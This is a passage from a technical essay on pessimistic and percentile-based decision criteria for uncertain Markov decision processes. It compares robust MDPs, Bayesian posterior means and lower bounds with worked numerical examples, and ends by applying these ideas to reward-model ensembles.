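The percentile criterion applies Kataoka's idea to this parameter uncertainty. It looks for the policy π and the highest level g for which

P( expected total reward of π ≥ g ) ≥ 1 − δ

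where the probability is over models of the environment, given the data. The expectation has already averaged over inherent randomness, so the gamble with known odds would carry no penalty here. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, developed this approach because strategies often perform differently from what their designers expect. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply a similar criterion to relief for disasters that develop slowly.

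If the transition probabilities are known and the posterior for the rewards is normal, the criterion becomes

mean value of π − z √( xᵀ Θ x )

Here x lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and Θ is the posterior covariance matrix of the rewards. This formula, from 2007, already penalizes the whole policy instead of each step. For example, if a policy collects 100 different rewards, each with an independent posterior standard deviation of 0.1, their undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 1, so the 5% penalty is 1.64. Penalizing each reward separately at the same 5% level would subtract 16.4 in total.

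This special case is easy to compute, but Delage and Mannor showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore often replace the quantile with a worst case over a set of models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. This is pessimism over a confidence set, and it predates Jin and colleagues' paper by ten years. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) use nested sets, one for each confidence level, to describe the uncertainty in more detail than a single set can.

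### Working backward through time

Quantiles of outcomes are hard to use in problems with several steps because the quantile of a total is generally not the sum of the steps' quantiles. Suppose each of two steps independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 96% and otherwise nothing. Each step's 5% quantile is 1, and these sum to 2. But the chance of at least one failure is 7.8%, so the 5% quantile of the total is 1. Expected rewards do add up, and if lower bounds on them all hold, the sum of those bounds is a lower bound on the expected total. A learner can therefore compute such bounds backward, one step at a time.

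*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) approximates the percentile criterion with a robust MDP, in which each state-action pair has its own set of possible transition probabilities. The learner calculates each action's value using the worst probabilities in its set, picks the best action, and repeats until the values converge. This closely resembles pessimistic value iteration, but it uses worst-case transition probabilities instead of subtracting a penalty.

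For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 60% and a state worth 0 with probability 40%. If the set allows the probabilities to change by a total of 0.2, the worst case is 50% each, and the action's value falls from 6 to 5. If both states were worth 6, the same uncertainty would not lower the action's value. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the set's width matters only in directions that change the value. They therefore shape the sets to be narrow in those directions, and report much better guarantees than earlier sets gave.

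The separate sets must all hold at once, so Behzadian and colleagues divide the accepted chance of failure among them. With 50 states, four actions and an overall failure chance of 5%, each set needs 99.975% confidence. They acknowledge that this becomes impractical with many states and actions. Pessimistic learners that penalize every state and action separately face the same difficulty.

### Guarantees relative to covered policies

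Whole-policy penalties, backward calculation and worst cases over confidence sets all existed before the recent theory of pessimism. That theory mainly adds a guarantee relative to the truly best policy, which depends on how well the data cover that one policy rather than all policies. Behzadian and colleagues bound the loss relative to the best policy under the percentile criterion, and that policy may be far from the truly best one.

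The older criterion has a similar guarantee, because the three-part argument for pessimism works for posterior quantiles too. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest 5% quantile, and π any fixed alternative. Given the data, there is a 95% chance that π̂ is worth at least its own 5% quantile, which is at least as high as π's 5% quantile. There is also a 95% chance that π is worth no more than its 95% quantile. With a probability of at least 90%, therefore,

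value of π − value of π̂ ≤ (95% quantile of π) − (5% quantile of π)

For a normal posterior, the right-hand side is 3.29 times the standard deviation for π. As in the bandit, uncertainty about other policies does not affect it. Extending the bound to the truly best policy takes a slightly longer argument, because which policy is best depends on the unknown parameters.

The newer papers used the same argument to work out how fast the loss shrinks with more data. The guarantee is more useful than a low quantile alone because it shows that the data worth collecting is data on actions a good policy would take.

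### Bounds for an option chosen after seeing the data

Kataoka's investor knows the distributions, so searching many portfolios cannot make a quantile wrong. When a learner has to estimate values, searching many options can make a quantile wrong, and the remedy depends on whether we trust a prior.

Suppose 100 options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each has one estimate with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 3.55, so its ordinary 95% lower bound, which subtracts 1.645, averages 1.90. That option's true value averages only 1.77, and the bound exceeds it about 57% of the time. A learner that divides the 5% error probability equally among the 100 options subtracts 3.29 instead. The lower bound for the option with the highest estimate then averages 0.26, and all 100 bounds hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time.

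A Bayesian who knows the distribution the true values were drawn from does not need this correction. The posterior mean is half the estimate, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71, and the chosen option's 5% quantile averages 0.61. That quantile exceeds the true value exactly 5% of the time, even though the option was chosen from 100, because the posterior already accounts for all the data. It is also a tighter bound than the corrected one.

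This protection can disappear if the prior is wrong. Suppose the true values are all 0, but the Bayesian assumes they vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest 5% quantile is then above 0 whenever the highest estimate exceeds 2.33, which happens 63% of the time. The corrected bound still fails at most 5% of the time.

Behzadian and colleagues describe the same trade-off for sequences of decisions. Their Bayesian criterion fixes the data and treats the environment as random, while their frequentist criterion fixes the environment and requires the bound to hold for at least 95% of the datasets it might produce. The frequentist version doesn't need a prior, but it may need an excessive amount of data without a good one.

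### Why not use the posterior mean?

A Bayesian who wants the highest average reward can object to lower bounds altogether. Given the data, an action's expected reward is its posterior mean, so the Bayesian maximizes it by choosing the action with the highest posterior mean. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can change the choice to an action with a lower expected reward, but never to one with a higher expected reward.

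Suppose the value of each of two actions has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first action has an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and the second has an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 1. The posterior mean is the estimate divided by 1 plus the squared standard error, which gives 0.99 and 1.00. Moving the estimates toward the prior has already removed nearly all of the second action's apparent advantage. The 5% posterior quantiles are 0.83 and −0.16, so a pessimistic learner takes the first action.

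The expected loss is only 0.01, but it can be larger. If the estimate for the second action is 3.0, that action's posterior mean is 1.50 and its 5% bound is 0.34. The pessimistic learner still takes the first action and gives up 0.51 on average. The upward bias of the highest estimate cannot justify this choice, because using the posterior mean, as Smith and Winkler proposed, already corrects for that bias.

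When a decision problem has several steps, a Bayesian also has to average a policy's value over the possible models. This average can differ from the policy's value under the average model. Suppose a machine survives each period with a probability of either 50% or 90%, and both are equally likely. It lasts two periods on average in the first case and ten in the second, so its expected lifetime is six periods. Using the average survival probability of 70% gives only 3.3 periods, so uncertainty raises the expected value in this case.

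Mannor describes an approximation that adds a correction for this effect. Mannor also describes a result with Delage showing that the corrected policy is nearly optimal under the percentile criterion when even the least-recorded part of the problem has many records. An uneven dataset may not meet this condition.

### Doubtful priors and worst cases

The strength of the objection depends on the prior, and the prior matters most for actions with little data. The table keeps the estimates of 1.0 and 2.0 and changes only the prior:

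| Prior mean and standard deviation | Posterior means: first, second action | 5% bounds: first, second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.83, −0.16 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00, 1.60 | 0.83, 0.13 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.96, 0.40 | 0.80, −0.34 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.82, −0.66 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.02, 2.50 | 0.86, 1.34 |

The first action's posterior mean barely changes across the priors, while the second's ranges from 0.40 to 2.50. Which action has the highest posterior mean depends on the prior, but the first action has the highest bound under every prior except the last. Someone who can't choose between the first four priors may reasonably prefer a decision that is the same under all of them. A sufficiently optimistic prior, like the one in the last row, can still change the pessimistic choice.

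The record may also inform the prior, since a rarely used treatment may be one that doctors expected to fail. If the fourth row's prior is applied only to the second action, that action's posterior mean is 0.50, so the Bayesian takes the first action without any penalty for uncertainty. Choosing the prior this way makes explicit the belief behind a low C*.

When the record counts are fixed, choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data has nearly the same worst-case guarantee as pessimism. This weakens another reply in favor of pessimism, that a posterior mean does well on average over the prior while a developer may want a guarantee for every possible environment. Xiao and colleagues' proof that no method can do much better in the worst case relies on Bayesian choices, because a method's worst-case loss is at least its average loss under any prior, and the Bayesian choice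 minimizes that average. Pessimism does have an advantage under other criteria, such as a low fixed C* or their weighted criterion.

A person may also dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Maxmin expected utility represents this attitude. With the first four priors as the set, the first action's lowest expected reward is 0.96 and the second's is 0.40, so the rule picks the first action without using a low quantile. But this is a preference, and acting on it lowers the average reward by 0.60 if the second prior is right. A developer would need to explain why users should accept that loss, especially when the same choice occurs thousands of times and good and bad results average out.

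A lower bound is useful even to someone who rejects it as a decision rule. Behzadian and colleagues point out that a low guarantee may persuade the people responsible to collect more data or try a different method before deploying a policy. A Bayesian could choose the second action for its posterior mean of 1.00 and still report its 5% bound of −0.16.

### What remains with neural ensembles?

An ensemble of reward models usually has neither a proven confidence set nor an exact posterior. Suppose, generously, that the true reward function and all k reward models were independent draws from the same posterior, which is the earlier case of errors with a correlation of 0.5. For a response picked in advance, the true reward would then be equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 values. It would fall below the ensemble's minimum with probability 1/(k + 1), or one in six for five models.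 Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 models.

Even this bound is subject to the optimizer's curse when a response is chosen to maximize it. The data fix an exact posterior quantile, but the minimum of five models also depends on which five the developer happened to train. Suppose 1,000 responses have independent true rewards, each with a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest minimum among them is typically about 0.7, but the chosen response's expected reward is still 0, and its true reward is below that minimum about three quarters of the time.

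As a result, a step in the argument for the guarantee relative to covered policies fails, because the chosen policy's lower bound can now exceed its true value. Good coverage of the best policy does not limit this excess, and only new evidence about the chosen policy's responses can show how large it is. Hahami and colleagues likewise warn that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution it is derived from.

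A low quantile of a few scores is also a crude summary. In the earlier example, two of ten reward models gave a suspect response −1 and the other eight gave it 2. Its 20% quantile is −1 and its 25% quantile is 2, so a small change in the chosen level reverses the comparison with an honest response worth 1. CVaR, which averages the lowest scores up to the chosen level, changes more gradually. Averaging the lowest half gives 0.8, which still puts the honest response first. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed rewards, which make their exponential formula unstable. Quantile reward models trained on people's ratings do not solve this problem, because they address the older concern, the spread of outcomes.

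Taking the worst case over a whole policy, rather than for each response, is easier to keep. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, another scores them 0 and 1, and a policy gives each response half the time. Taking the minimum for each response gives the policy a value of 0. Averaging each model's scores first and then taking the minimum gives 0.5, which is the policy's average score under either model. If the developer also subtracts each model's average score for a set of reference responses to the same prompts, constant offsets between the models' scores cancel. Most reward ensembles take the minimum or subtract the variance separately for each response, so they lose this advantage, even though keeping it requires no additional reward models.
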